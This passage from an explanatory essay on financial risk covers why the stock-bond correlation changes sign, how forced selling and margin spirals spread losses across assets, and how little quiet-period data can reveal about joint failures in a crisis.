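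The ten-year yield fell that week, so existing bonds gained value, but some investors still saw no flight to safety. In *The stock market faces a worrying scenario* (Brady, 2026), a wealth manager complains that the yield was still near 5% after the S&P 500 had lost more than 11% from its October highs. A high yield keeps borrowing expensive, but existing bonds lose value only when the yield rises.

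| Fall in stocks | Main trigger | Treasuries |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Financial crisis | Rose |
| Early 2020 | Covid | Rose |
| 2022 | Inflation and rising interest rates | Fell |
| April 2025 | Tariffs | Fell |
| January 2026 | Trade tensions | Fell |
| March 2026 | War and oil prices | Fell |
| November 2026 | Doubts about technology companies | Rose |

So Oxford Economics was right about the sell-offs of early 2026 but not about the one in November. A few sell-offs can't establish the whole year's correlation, because it also depends on ordinary days, and stocks and bonds moved in opposite directions for part of the year.

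### Is high inflation enough to explain it?

The simplest explanation is that the correlation turns positive when inflation is high. This fits the 1970s and 2022. But American inflation rose sharply in 2021, and the correlation that year was still negative. Roncalli's figures for other countries also cause problems for this explanation:

| Country | December 2019 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.36 | 0.62 |
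| Germany | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| Britain | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Japan | −0.67 | 0.21 |
| Italy | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Greece | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| China | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| Norway | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Egypt | −0.13 | −0.26 |

China, Norway and Egypt were the only countries in his sample with a negative correlation at the end of 2024. China had almost no inflation that year, which fits the explanation, but inflation in Egypt was above 20%.

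Koesterich thinks the stability of inflation matters as well as its level. By late 2025, US inflation was still above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, but its monthly readings varied less than at any time since early 2020. He argues that the correlation between stocks and bonds has usually been modestly negative when inflation was this stable. The fall in both in early 2026 is consistent with this, because a war that disrupts oil supplies makes future inflation harder to predict.

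In *Macroeconomic Drivers of Stocks and Bonds*, a study for the CFA Institute, Baumann, Nazemi and Fabozzi (2025) searched 127 monthly indicators from 1959 to 2023 for the best predictors of the correlation. Employment at makers of nondurable goods and new manufacturing orders predicted it better than inflation did. This is a reason not to rely on inflation alone, but it is weak evidence about causes. The correlation changed sign only about twice in that period, and with 127 candidates, some slow-moving series would probably line up with the changes by chance. Manufacturing orders may also predict the correlation because they indicate whether the economy is heading into a recession, which matters in the next explanation.

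### Inflation in booms and inflation in recessions

If inflation rises in booms and falls in recessions, a recession lowers both profits and bond yields, so stocks fall and bonds gain. Cieslak and Pflueger call this "good" inflation and link it to demand shocks. They link "bad" inflation, which rises in recessions, to supply shocks, and in those recessions stocks and bonds fall together. Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira (2020) found that American inflation changed from bad to good around 2000, just when the correlation changed sign.

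That is a single coincidence, and many other things changed around 2000. Bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices provide a further test, because inflation doesn't erode their value. Campbell and colleagues compared them with ordinary bonds and split β into a real part and an inflation part. Before 2000, most of the positive β in Britain came from inflation. The United States had no inflation-linked bonds for most of that period. After 2000, both parts were negative.

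The recent rise looks different because, since 2023, the real part has contributed substantially to it, while the inflation part has risen only a little when averaged over three years. But over shorter periods, the inflation part has responded to news much as the theory predicts. It rose in the United States, Britain and the eurozone around the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which threatened energy supplies everywhere. It rose only in Britain around the British government's "mini-budget" of September 2022, which unsettled expectations of inflation mainly there. Two events aren't many, but the contrast between countries makes a coincidence less likely.

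Campbell and colleagues discuss a separate explanation for the real part, which depends on how long booms last. If good news today means more growth to come, stocks rise, but real interest rates also rise, so bonds fall. If people expect a boom to reverse, real interest rates fall and bonds can rise with stocks. Campbell and colleagues cite evidence that American growth became more persistent in the late 1990s, which would help to explain the negative correlation after 2000.

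### What central banks add

A supply shock does most damage to stocks if the central bank responds to the inflation by raising interest rates until the economy slows. In the two-shock model, imagine the extreme case of a central bank that doesn't respond at all, so that supply shocks still hurt bonds through inflation but no longer affect stocks. The stock return is then simply d. The correlations become:

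| | Central bank fights supply-driven inflation | Central bank does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly demand shocks | −0.60 | −0.89 |
| Mostly supply shocks | +0.60 | −0.45 |

Only one of the four combinations gives a positive correlation. In *Back to the 1980s or Not?*, Pflueger (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model of the economy. In her model, the positive β of the 1980s arose only when large supply shocks were combined with a central bank that reacted strongly to inflation.

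This would explain why the American correlation turned positive in 2022 rather than 2021. Supply problems had already pushed up prices in 2021, but the Federal Reserve did not start raising interest rates until March 2022. In this explanation, a stricter central bank changes how strongly stocks respond to a given supply shock, which is different from a change in the mix of shocks. Both changes may have contributed to the losses of 2022. Pflueger's result depends on the assumptions of her model, but the timing of events after 2020 gives it some support, since she first developed the model to explain the 1980s and the 2000s.

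### Flight to safety

Campbell and colleagues define flight to safety as a fall in stock prices that occurs because investors have become less willing to take risks or expect more risk. Whether government bonds then gain depends on whether investors regard them as safe. If bonds do well in recessions, frightened investors will sell stocks and pay more for bonds, which is the popular explanation for a negative correlation in crises. If bonds do badly in recessions, the same investors will sell both and move into short-term assets such as Treasury bills.

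Flight to safety should therefore strengthen whichever sign the correlation already has. Campbell and colleagues tested this by comparing β with two indicators of high risk premia: low consumption relative to its recent past, and low stock prices relative to dividends. When risk premia were high, β tended to be more positive before 2000 and more negative after. The pattern is suggestive, but it isn't statistically significant for ordinary British bonds after 2000, and the data end in early 2022, so they cover almost none of the recent period of positive correlation.

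If this is right, crises make bonds a better hedge in one regime and a worse one in the other. Fear can explain the size of the gain in Treasuries in 2008, but not why they rose rather than fell.

### Government debt and unpredictable policy

Investors may also trust government bonds less when governments borrow heavily. Adrian, Kramer and Malik (2026) point out in an IMF article, *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs*, that governments have issued far more bonds since 2020 while central banks have been reducing their holdings. Private investors have had to buy more bonds as a result, and they demand a higher return for holding long-term ones. If worries about debt grow in a sell-off, investors demand an even higher return, and bond prices fall along with stocks.

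International evidence suggests that trust in the borrower matters more than the amount of debt. *Stock-Bond Correlation* (Portelli and Roncalli, 2024) reports that the correlation in Italy and Spain has been positive since the eurozone debt crisis of 2010. In December 2019, it was highest in Greece, which had defaulted in 2012, and lowest in Japan, whose government owed more than twice the country's annual output. American debt was also higher in November 2026, when Treasuries rose as stocks fell, than in April 2025, when both fell. Debt may make joint losses more likely, but it can't be the only cause of the changes in sign.

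Another possible cause is unpredictable trade policy. *Trade uncertainty impact on stock-bond correlations* (2026) finds that the correlation between American stocks and bonds rises when uncertainty about trade is high, and under Republican presidents. The first result fits April 2025 and January 2026, when stocks and bonds fell together, since tariffs raise costs much as other supply shocks do. The second is less convincing, because there have been few changes of president and both also fell in 2022, under a Democrat.

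Of these explanations, the mix of shocks combined with central banks' response fits the most evidence. It explains the change around 2000, the delay between the inflation of 2021 and the joint losses of 2022, and the opposite movements of Treasuries in March and November 2026. It is harder to apply in advance, because an investor would have to predict which kind of shock will come next.

### Hedges that add to losses

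An investor who estimates a hedge in one regime can end up worse off in another than if she had not hedged. When demand shocks dominate, the best hedge for each dollar of stocks is $1.20 of bonds bought with borrowed money, which reduces volatility from 2.24 to 1.79, or by 20%. If supply shocks then come to dominate, the same hedge raises volatility to 3.22, 44% more than that of the stocks alone. The hedge for Dutch shares in the second section still helped when the link strengthened, although it had become too small, but this one does harm because the correlation between stocks and bonds has changed sign.

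Bonds can still be worth holding when the correlation is positive. Even in the regime with mostly supply shocks, a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds has a volatility of 1.65, compared with 2.24 for stocks alone. Opalesque (2026) reports that the fund manager AQR therefore criticises investors who respond to a positive correlation by replacing bonds with assets that carry more stock market risk. But replacing the bonds with cash would reduce the volatility further, to 1.34. In the other regime, where bonds offset losses on stocks, the portfolio with bonds has a volatility of 1.13, lower than the one with cash.

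More data on crises would not necessarily have warned investors about 2022. Treasuries had offset stock losses in both of the long American bear markets since 2000, so a model estimated on those years would have predicted that the hedge would work best in a crisis. In January 2019, a JPMorgan Asset Management strategist told the Los Angeles Times, in *Bonds may be back as your best hedge against stock market doom* (2019), that she found it hard to imagine inflation causing prolonged losses in both markets. Her reason was that central banks were credible, which had been true for most of the period since 2000.

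Sorting periods into calm and crisis is not enough to determine the sign of the correlation. Šikić fitted a Markov-switching model to stocks and found that they were in their turbulent regime for 87% of trading days in 2022 and 76% in 2008. By this measure both years were the same kind of crisis, but Treasuries fell in 2022 and rose in 2008. A model of both assets would need at least two crisis regimes with correlations of opposite sign, and there have been too few crises to estimate either regime precisely.

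Garcia and Tsafack's finding that stocks and bonds were only weakly dependent calls for similar caution. They published it in 2009, long before stocks and bonds fell together in 2022, and a weak average link may combine a positive link in some years with a negative one in others. Adrian and colleagues want regulators' stress tests, which estimate how much banks and funds would lose in a crisis, to include a failure of the usual correlation. An investor can do the same by calculating the loss from a stock crash twice, once with bonds rising and once with bonds falling.

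## What makes losses spread from one asset to another?

In the two-shock model, stocks and bonds fell together because the same bad news hurt both. Losses can also spread between two assets that have no news in common. If the same investors own both and lose money on one, they may have to sell the other. Such sales can link two markets that weren't linked before the first loss, so they are a possible cause of contagion in the sense of links that strengthen after a shock.

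### Forced selling

Leverage is the ratio of a fund's assets to its own money. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own, borrows $90 million and buys $100 million of bonds, so its leverage is ten. If the bonds lose $5 million in value, the fund has $95 million of bonds and still owes $90 million. Only $5 million is now its own, so its leverage has risen to 19. To get back to ten, it can keep only $50 million of bonds and must sell $45 million. In general, a fund that returns to a leverage of L after a loss must sell L − 1 dollars of assets for each dollar it lost.

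Now suppose that half the bonds were Russian and half Brazilian, and that only the Russian ones fell, by 10%. If the fund wants to keep an even split, it sells $25 million of the Brazilian bonds, which had not fallen, and only $20 million of the Russian ones.

A second fund has the same size and leverage but owns only Brazilian bonds. If every $25 million of sales lowers their price by 2%, the first fund's sales cost the second fund $2 million. It then has to sell $18 million of bonds, which lowers the price again.

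| Round | Seller | Sales of Brazilian bonds | Fall in their price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First fund | $25.0 million | 2.0% |
| 2 | Second fund | $18.0 million | 1.4% |
| 3 | Second fund | $10.4 million | 0.8% |
| All later rounds | Second fund | $9.2 million | 0.7% |

Brazilian bonds fall about 5% without any bad news about Brazil, and the second fund loses about 42% of its own money. Further sales by the first fund would make the fall larger. If $25 million of sales lowered the price by 1% instead of 2%, the total fall would be about 1.5%, a reduction of more than two thirds.

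An investor without debts would not have had to sell, and might have bought. How far losses spread depends on how much the holders have borrowed and how much cash other investors have ready.

### When lenders demand more

The leverage limit in the example was fixed, but lenders often tighten such limits in a crisis by raising the margin, the part of an asset's price that a trader must pay with their own money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2007), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, give examples from the crash of October 1987. The margin on a futures contract for the S&P 500 rose from $5,000 to $15,000, so the same capital supported only a third as many contracts. One New York bank raised its margin for certain borrowers from 20% to 25%, which cuts the largest position a borrower can hold by a fifth, even if the borrower has lost nothing.

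Their model contains traders who buy when other investors are in a hurry to sell, and lenders who set margins to cover all but the worst 1% of price moves. The lenders can't tell whether a price has fallen because of bad news or because of hurried sales, so they respond to any large move by raising the margin. In one example, an asset's price was 130, bad news has reduced its value to 120, and other investors want to sell 40 shares. The margin per share is

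2.326 × (5 + 0.3 × size of the price change).

At a price of 120, the margin is 18.6 per share, so traders with 750 of capital can afford 40 shares, just enough to sustain that price. But the market can also settle at about 86.5. The larger fall raises the margin to 42, so the traders can afford only 18 shares, which keeps the price down. If the traders first lose 150 of their capital, they can afford only 32 shares at 120, so the market has to settle at a low price. Losing a fifth of their capital can therefore make the price drop by more than a quarter, with no further news about the asset.

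Once the market is in this state, each further dollar that the traders lose lowers the price by

1 / (cm − sx − y).

Here m is the margin per share, and c is how many fewer shares other investors want to sell when the price falls by a dollar. The term sx describes a margin spiral, in which the traders hold x shares and the margin on each rises by s when the price falls by a dollar. The term y describes a loss spiral, in which the traders lose money on the y shares they already owned as the price falls. Suppose cm is 100, and sx and y are each 30. Without either spiral, a dollar of losses lowers the price by 1 cent. It lowers the price by 1.4 cents with one spiral and by 2.5 cents with both, so the two together add more to the fall than the sum of their separate effects.

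The spirals connect different assets because traders use one pool of capital for all of them. When capital is short, traders move it to wherever each dollar of margin earns the most, so in the model all of their assets become hard to trade at the same moment. The most volatile assets are affected most because they need the largest margins.

If lenders knew that a price was only temporarily low, they could safely lower the margin because they would expect the price to recover. But margins on S&P 500 futures rose in the crises of 1987, 1990 and 1998, which suggests that lenders often can't tell whether a low price is temporary, or don't want to take the risk.

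### Investors who retreat after losses

Investors may also sell when no lender demands it. In *Contagion as a Wealth Effect*, Kyle and Xiong (2001) modelled two markets that share a group of traders who bet that unusual prices will return to normal. When these traders lose money, they sell in both markets, and returns become more volatile and more correlated.

In calm times, the same traders usually reduce volatility by trading against random price movements, according to *Convergence trading with wealth effects* (2001). A fall in price makes an asset a better bargain, but the resulting loss leaves the traders less able to bear risk. After a large enough loss, the second effect outweighs the first, and they sell into a falling market. The paper's example is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. An analyst who studied such traders only in calm years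 would conclude that they make markets safer.

### A crowded strategy in August 2007

Many hedge funds that choose shares by computer hold market-neutral portfolios. They buy some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly affect them. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful of these funds had record losses.

Funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this kind in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). Each day the strategy bought American shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The last column of the table assumes that the fund's positions, for and against, total eight times its own money.

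| Date | S&P 500 | Strategy without leverage | Strategy with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | +1.4% | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −3.0% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 August | 0.0% | +5.9% | +23.7% |

The strategy lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday even though the market rose, so a general fall in shares can't explain those losses. Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or a bank's trading desk, perhaps short of cash after losses on mortgages, rapidly closed a market-neutral portfolio. To do so, it had to sell the shares it owned and buy back those it had bet against. Similar funds owned many of the same shares and had bet against many of the same ones, so they lost money on both. They then reduced their own positions, which spread the losses further.

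Most of the loss reversed on Friday, as one would expect if hurried trades rather than bad news had moved the prices. A leveraged fund that kept its positions all week lost about 5.5%. One that closed them on Thursday evening had lost about 25% in three days and missed the recovery.

Competition had made funds more vulnerable. As the strategy became more popular, its average daily return without leverage fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a fund that wanted to keep earning the 1998 return needed leverage of almost eight instead of two. The lower returns gave funds a reason to borrow more, and with more borrowing, each loss would lead to larger sales.

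Forced selling had also spread through bond markets in August 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. Khandani and Lo write that the simulated strategy showed "not a single sign of stress" that month. This is slightly too strong, since their figures include a loss of 1.6% on 31 August and a gain of 6.6% the next day, but there was no run of losses like the one in 2007. They suggest the trouble didn't spread because fewer firms traded both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios in 1998, and because the share funds were smaller and borrowed less. The 1998 crisis was therefore a poor guide to whether trouble in bonds could later spread to these funds.

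In a sequel, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo examined about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. A simulated strategy of buying from hurried sellers and selling to hurried buyers lost money in the week of 6 August but was profitable before and after. They infer that funds had been closing positions since July, and that the firms that normally take the other side of such trades began withdrawing capital on 8 August. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) illustrates the same idea by comparing a market-neutral strategy's returns in August 2007 with the price path that a model predicts when everyone sells at once. All this evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records.

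### Investors who change their minds

A crisis can also make investors reassess assets they had trusted, much as Enron's collapse made lenders doubt other companies' accounts. In *Global Crises and Equity Market Contagion*, Bekaert, Ehrmann and colleagues looked for this in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. They used a model to predict the returns of industry portfolios in 55 countries, and counted increases in the portfolios' sensitivities and correlations as contagion if the model did not explain them.

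Contagion from the United States was statistically clear but small. Industries' sensitivity to their own country's stock market rose much more, by about half on average. The effect was worse in countries with weaker economies. This fits the idea that investors re-examined each country and lost confidence in the weak ones. A fund that needed cash would have had less reason to distinguish between countries, but it might still have sold its weakest holdings first, so the pattern doesn't rule out forced selling.

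### Selling pressure or shared fear?

Markets can fall together without anyone having to sell. Either a large piece of bad news or a general rise in risk aversion can cause this. The Forbes–Rigobon formula shows that such news can raise the correlation between markets without changing any link between them. To see the effect of risk aversion, consider a share that investors expect to pay $8 a year for ever. It is worth $100 to people who demand a return of 8%, but only $80 to people who demand 10%. If investors everywhere became this much more cautious, all such shares would lose 20% of their value, and hardly any would need to change hands.

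If losses spread through shared fear, the riskiest assets would probably fall most. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model predicts the same pattern for forced selling, because risky assets need larger margins. Ownership is a better clue to the cause, because shared fear should affect two equally risky shares alike, while forced selling should mainly hit the one whose owners are in financial trouble.

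Boyer, Kumagai and Yuan (2006), in *How do crises spread?*, divided emerging-market shares into those that foreigners could buy and those that they could not, and measured how closely each group moved with the stock market of the country in crisis. News about the local economy should affect both groups, but foreign investors who need cash can sell only the first. Both groups moved more closely with the crisis country's market in volatile periods, and the increase was greater for the shares open to foreigners. Boyer, Kumagai and Yuan conclude that crises spread through the holdings of international investors rather than through changes in economic conditions.

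A larger rise in correlation for the accessible shares would not be enough to prove this. Suppose their correlation with the crisis country is normally 0.35, and that of the other shares is 0.20. If the variance of the crisis country's returns rises to 6.5 times its normal level, as Hong Kong's did, the Forbes–Rigobon formula gives correlations of 0.69 and 0.46, rises of 0.34 and 0.26, even if no link has changed. Accessible companies may also differ in other ways that matter in a crisis, such as exporting more, so a convincing comparison has to allow for both the higher variance and these differences.

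Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite two other findings that are harder to explain by news or fear. Coughenour and Saad (2004) studied specialists, the firms responsible for keeping trade going in particular shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Ease of trading moved together more closely among shares with the same specialist than among other shares, and this effect was stronger when the specialist had less capital. There is no obvious reason why economic news would affect shares according to which specialist handles them. But the evidence is about how easy the shares were to trade, and doesn't directly show whether their prices fell together.

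Mitchell, Pulvino and Pedersen (2007) examined convertible bonds, which their owners can exchange for shares. An analyst can estimate a convertible bond's value from the prices of the company's shares and ordinary bonds. After the hedge funds that usually buy convertible bonds lost capital, prices fell significantly below these estimates. Bad news about the companies should have lowered the estimates too, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

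Withdrawals from mutual funds allow a similar test. A fund whose customers want their money back has to sell whatever it owns, so researchers can compare the shares it holds with similar shares held by funds that kept their customers. If the shares held by the fund with withdrawals fall further and later recover, selling pressure is the likely cause. The test is weaker if customers left because they correctly expected those shares to do badly.

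Selling pressure and fear can also reinforce each other. In Kyle and Xiong's model, losses make one group of investors more risk-averse, so they sell. Selling pressure and fear are therefore very hard to tell apart from prices alone.

### March 2020 and August 2024

Treasuries gained over the Covid crash as a whole, but between 9 and 18 March 2020 they fell along with stocks. The ten-year yield rose from about 0.5% to 1.2%, enough to lower the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 6%, while the S&P 500 lost about 13%. Fear and bad economic news normally increase demand for Treasuries, so a rush for cash explains the fall better. Investors who needed dollars sold Treasuries because they could still find buyers for them, and hedge funds that had bought Treasuries with borrowed money had to cut their positions. The yield fell back to about 0.7% by the end of the month, after the Federal Reserve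 promised to buy as many Treasuries as the market needed.

On 5 August 2024, Japan's Nikkei share index fell 12.4% and the S&P 500 fell 3%. Many investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy assets elsewhere. When the Bank of Japan raised its interest rate on 31 July, the yen strengthened, which made their debts more expensive to repay. Weak American employment figures had also worried investors, so news probably caused part of the fall. But the Nikkei gained 10.2% the next day, which left it about 3.5% below its level before the fall. It is hard to think of news that would justify both moves.

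### Limits that do not bind in calm times

Suppose the fund with Russian and Brazilian bonds had started with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of debt, under the same leverage limit of ten. It could have lost about $11 million without having to sell anything. Each further dollar of losses would have forced it to sell nine dollars of bonds. Decades of records with smaller losses would show no effect of Russian losses on Brazilian bonds, because the fund would not have had to sell any bonds in those years.

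In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, too, the price equals the asset's value as long as the traders have capital to spare, and a small change in their wealth doesn't affect it. Traders who see a risk of reaching their limit hold back in advance, which could give some warning, but this effect also disappears when capital is plentiful. Prices in calm times therefore reveal very little about how much selling a large loss would cause. Data on what funds own and how much they have borrowed would reveal more, but in August 2007 even the funds' own managers may not have known how many others held the same positions.

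## What can data from quiet times say about joint failure in a crisis?

A long record may contain no joint failures only because no crisis occurred during that time. If a crisis has a 5% chance of beginning each year, the chance that 30 years contain none is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. A bank would need 59 years of records to be 95% sure of including at least one crisis.

Even a record that includes crises may contain no joint failures. In the first section's example, one year in ten is a crisis, and the two companies are linked only by the shared state. The chance of seeing no joint failure in thirty years is then 75%. If crises also tighten the link, the chance is still 54%. A thirty-year record with no joint failures is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the link doesn't tighten, so it is weak evidence that the link doesn't tighten.

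### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n and lower when p is higher. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use the "rule of three" when an event has not happened in more than 30 trials. The rule takes 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p. If none of 100 patients has died from an operation, the upper end for the risk of death is 3%.

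The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If all 100 patients were young and healthy, it doesn't cover frail ones. The same goes for regimes. Suppose two stock markets have not both fallen by more than 5% on any of 1,000 calm days. The limit for calm days is 0.3%. If one day in ten belongs to a crisis, the limit for all days together is

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.3%,

because the calm days place no limit at all on what happens on crisis days. With a million calm days, it would still be 10%.

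The trials also have to be independent. A bank whose 1,000 borrowers all survive a good year does not have 1,000 independent trials, because it has observed them in only one state of the economy.

### What separate probabilities allow

If we know only that one event has probability p and another has probability q, the probability that both happen can be anything in this range:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q).

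The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds limit how often two events can occur together, given the probability of each. The upper bound is the probability of the rarer event, since the two can't occur together more often than that event occurs. The lower bound is above zero only when the events are so common that they have to overlap. Two events that each have a probability of 1% can therefore occur together with any probability from zero to 1%. Assuming independence gives 0.01%, which could be up to a hundred times too low, or too high.

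The probability that several events all occur is at most the smallest of their individual probabilities. It is at least the sum of those probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of events, or zero if that is negative. If ten events each have a probability of 90%, the probability that all ten occur can be anywhere from zero to 90%. It would be about 35% if the events were independent.

Even perfect knowledge of calm years may barely narrow the range of possible joint failure rates. In the two-company example, suppose we know that the companies fail together in 0.04% of calm years and that each fails in 30% of crisis years. Joint failures could then happen anywhere from once in 2,800 years to once in 33 years, depending entirely on how the companies are linked in a crisis.

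### Independent in pairs, dependent as three

Even complete knowledge of every pair of risks does not settle how often three of them fail together. Suppose a plant has three pumps. Each fails in 10% of years, and any two fail in the same year exactly 1% of the time, as independence requires. All three can still fail together with any probability from zero to 1%:

| Pumps that fail in a year | Fully independent | All three never fail together | If two fail, so does the third |
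|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 73% | 72% |
| Exactly one | 24.3% | 24% | 27% |
| Exactly two | 2.7% | 3% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0% | 1% |

An engineer who tested the pumps for dependence two at a time would find none in any column, however long the records. But all the pumps fail together ten times as often in the last column as in the first, and only that joint failure stops a plant that can run on one pump.

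A correlation matrix has the same limitation, since it describes only pairs. A hundred stocks have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The Gaussian and t copulas give probabilities for larger groups, but those probabilities come from the assumed shape of the copula. Mori's default models could therefore match for every pair of companies and still imply very different losses in bad years.

### How large could the total loss be?

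Banks usually know more about each separate risk than about how the risks combine. They often measure the total by value-at-risk, which at the 99% level is the loss they should exceed in only 1% of years. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) introduced an algorithm that calculates how high or low the value-at-risk of a total can be when we know only each risk's own distribution.

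To find the highest value, the algorithm lists the worst outcomes of each risk in its own column, so that every row is a scenario in which all the risks turn out badly. It reorders one column to put its largest losses beside the smallest row totals of the other columns, and repeats this for each column in turn until none needs reordering. The smallest row total is then the estimate.

The result can be worse than if all the risks rose and fell together. Suppose that two risks each cause losses of 10, 20 and 30 in their three worst years out of a hundred. If the largest losses coincide, the totals are 20, 40 and 60. If each risk's loss of 30 coincides with the other's loss of 10, and the two losses of 20 coincide, the total is 40 in all three years. A bank with capital of 39 would fail in two years out of a hundred in the first case but three in the second, because in the first case some of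 the damage falls in a year when the bank would have failed anyway.

Aas and Puccetti (2014) applied the algorithm to DNB, Norway's largest bank, in *Bounds on total economic capital*. DNB faces six types of risk, including losses on loans, losses in financial markets and losses at its life insurance company. It wants enough capital to cover its losses in all but 0.03% of years, which is about the yearly default rate of companies with an AA credit rating, the rating DNB aims for.

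| Assumption about dependence | Capital needed (billion kroner) |
|---|---|
| Most favourable possible | 62.2 |
| Independent risks | 66.2 |
| DNB's own model | 77.9 |
| Risks that always rise and fall together | 93.8 |
| Least favourable possible | 105.9 |

DNB's model uses a t copula with six degrees of freedom. The bank had no data on all six risks together, so it relied on expert opinion to choose the copula. The least favourable case requires 36% more capital than this model does.

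The range is fairly narrow because loans dominate, needing 61.9 billion kroner alone. It can be far wider for risks of equal size. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with eight identical risks that occasionally cause very large losses. Each loses more than about 31 in one year out of a thousand. The total loss exceeded equally rarely can be anywhere from 31 to 465, depending on how the risks are related, and it is 245 if they always rise and fall together.

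Data on ordinary years do little to lower the upper end of such a range. The worst case depends only on how the extreme losses combine, so the ordinary losses can be linked in whatever way makes the overall correlation zero without changing the worst case. Aas and Puccetti point out that a bank therefore does not reduce its worst case by assuming a low correlation between its risks. Information about the dependence within groups of risks would reduce the worst case considerably, but only if that information covered the extremes. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) gives bounds for cases where the dependence is partly known.

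All these ranges hold only if the separate distributions are correct. DNB had few records of operational losses (from fraud or system failures, for example) and poor data on business risk, so its true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

### Evidence that carries over to a crisis

Earlier crises are the most direct evidence, but there are usually few of them. If two risks have not failed together in any of three crises, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability that they will do so in the next one is 63%. After ten such crises it is still 26%. One joint failure in three crises proves that the two risks can fail together, but the 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 1% to 91%.

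The next crisis may also work differently from past ones. The market-neutral strategy that lost heavily in August 2007 was almost unaffected by the crisis of August 1998.

Data from other countries can give us more crises to study. If each of 20 countries has a 5% chance of a crisis every year, we should expect about 30 crises in 30 years. But a worldwide crisis that hits all 20 is closer to one observation than to 20, and the countries may differ in ways that matter. Before 2022, an American investor could have seen from the positive correlation between Greek stocks and bonds that government bonds don't always offset losses on stocks. But the Greek data was little help in predicting what would go wrong in 2022, because Greek bonds had fallen on doubts about the government's ability to pay, while the problem in 2022 was inflation.

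Knowing about a shared mechanism can be more useful than having a long record. Suppose each of two pumps fails in 3% of years, and an engineer sees that both run on the same power supply, which fails in 1% of years. Both pumps then fail together in at least 1% of years, about eleven times the 0.09% that independence would give. There is a 74% chance that thirty years of records would contain no power failure, so the wiring diagram is better evidence here than the pumps' history. The engineer still needs to know how often the supply fails, but can learn that from other plants.

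In finance, data on what funds own and owe can show how the funds might fail together, even before any of them has reached its borrowing limit.

Because crisis data are scarce, banks and regulators also use stress scenarios. The Basel Committee's "stressed calibration", which Embrechts and colleagues mention, similarly bases risk models on a period of stress.

### Correlations implied by option prices

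Option prices reflect traders' views about crises that recent data don't contain. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. It is worth more when large moves are more likely, so an analyst can work backwards from its price to the volatility that traders seem to expect.

Options exist both on share indices and on the shares in them. Comparing the two gives an implied correlation, because an index is volatile only if its shares move together. For n equally weighted shares with the same volatility, the portfolio formula in the first section gives

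implied correlation = [(index volatility / share volatility)² − 1/n] / (1 − 1/n).

If option prices imply a volatility of 40% for each of 500 shares and 25% for the index, the implied correlation is 0.39. If the index's implied volatility rises to 30% while the shares stay at 40%, the implied correlation rises to 0.56.

In *Option-Implied Correlations and the Price of Correlation Risk*, Driessen, Maenhout and Vilkov (2013) calculated daily implied correlations from 1996 to 2012, using a version of this formula for unequal shares. They then tested how well these predicted the shares' average correlation over the next 30 days. The table shows how much of the variation in that later correlation each predictor explained.

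| Predictor | S&P 500 | Dow Jones index of 30 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over the past 30 days | 37% | 37% |
| Implied correlation | 36% | 31% |
| Both | 42% | 42% |

Option prices alone predicted about as well as the recent past for the S&P 500 and slightly worse for the Dow Jones. Using both explained about five percentage points more of the variation than the recent past alone, so traders had some information that recent returns did not contain. More than half of the variation remained unexplained.

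Implied correlations were also too high on average, at 0.395 for the S&P 500 compared with an actual 0.326. Driessen and colleagues interpret the gap as a premium that investors pay for insurance, because index options pay off when shares fall together. A risk manager therefore has to adjust the implied figure downwards. By the study's estimates, an implied correlation of 0.60 predicts an actual one of about 0.46, with a typical error of 0.11 or 0.12.

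The right adjustment varies over time. The implied correlation averaged 0.36 in both 1996–2001 and 2002–2007, but the average actual correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.33. Traders in the 1990s were either too pessimistic or paying more for insurance, and a risk manager at the time could not easily have known which.

Implied correlation peaked during the crises of 1997, 1998, 2001 and 2008, so option prices clearly react to crises, but it is less clear that they give much warning. The percentages in the table cover all days, most of them ordinary, and a forecast of the average correlation doesn't determine how often shares will crash together. Options don't exist for many risks, including most loans to small companies.

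### Do wide bounds justify alarm?

This reasoning does not justify assuming the worst case. If the evidence allows a joint probability anywhere from zero to 1%, choosing 1% is no more justified than choosing zero. The width of the range shows how little we know about the dependence, and is not evidence that the dependence is strong.

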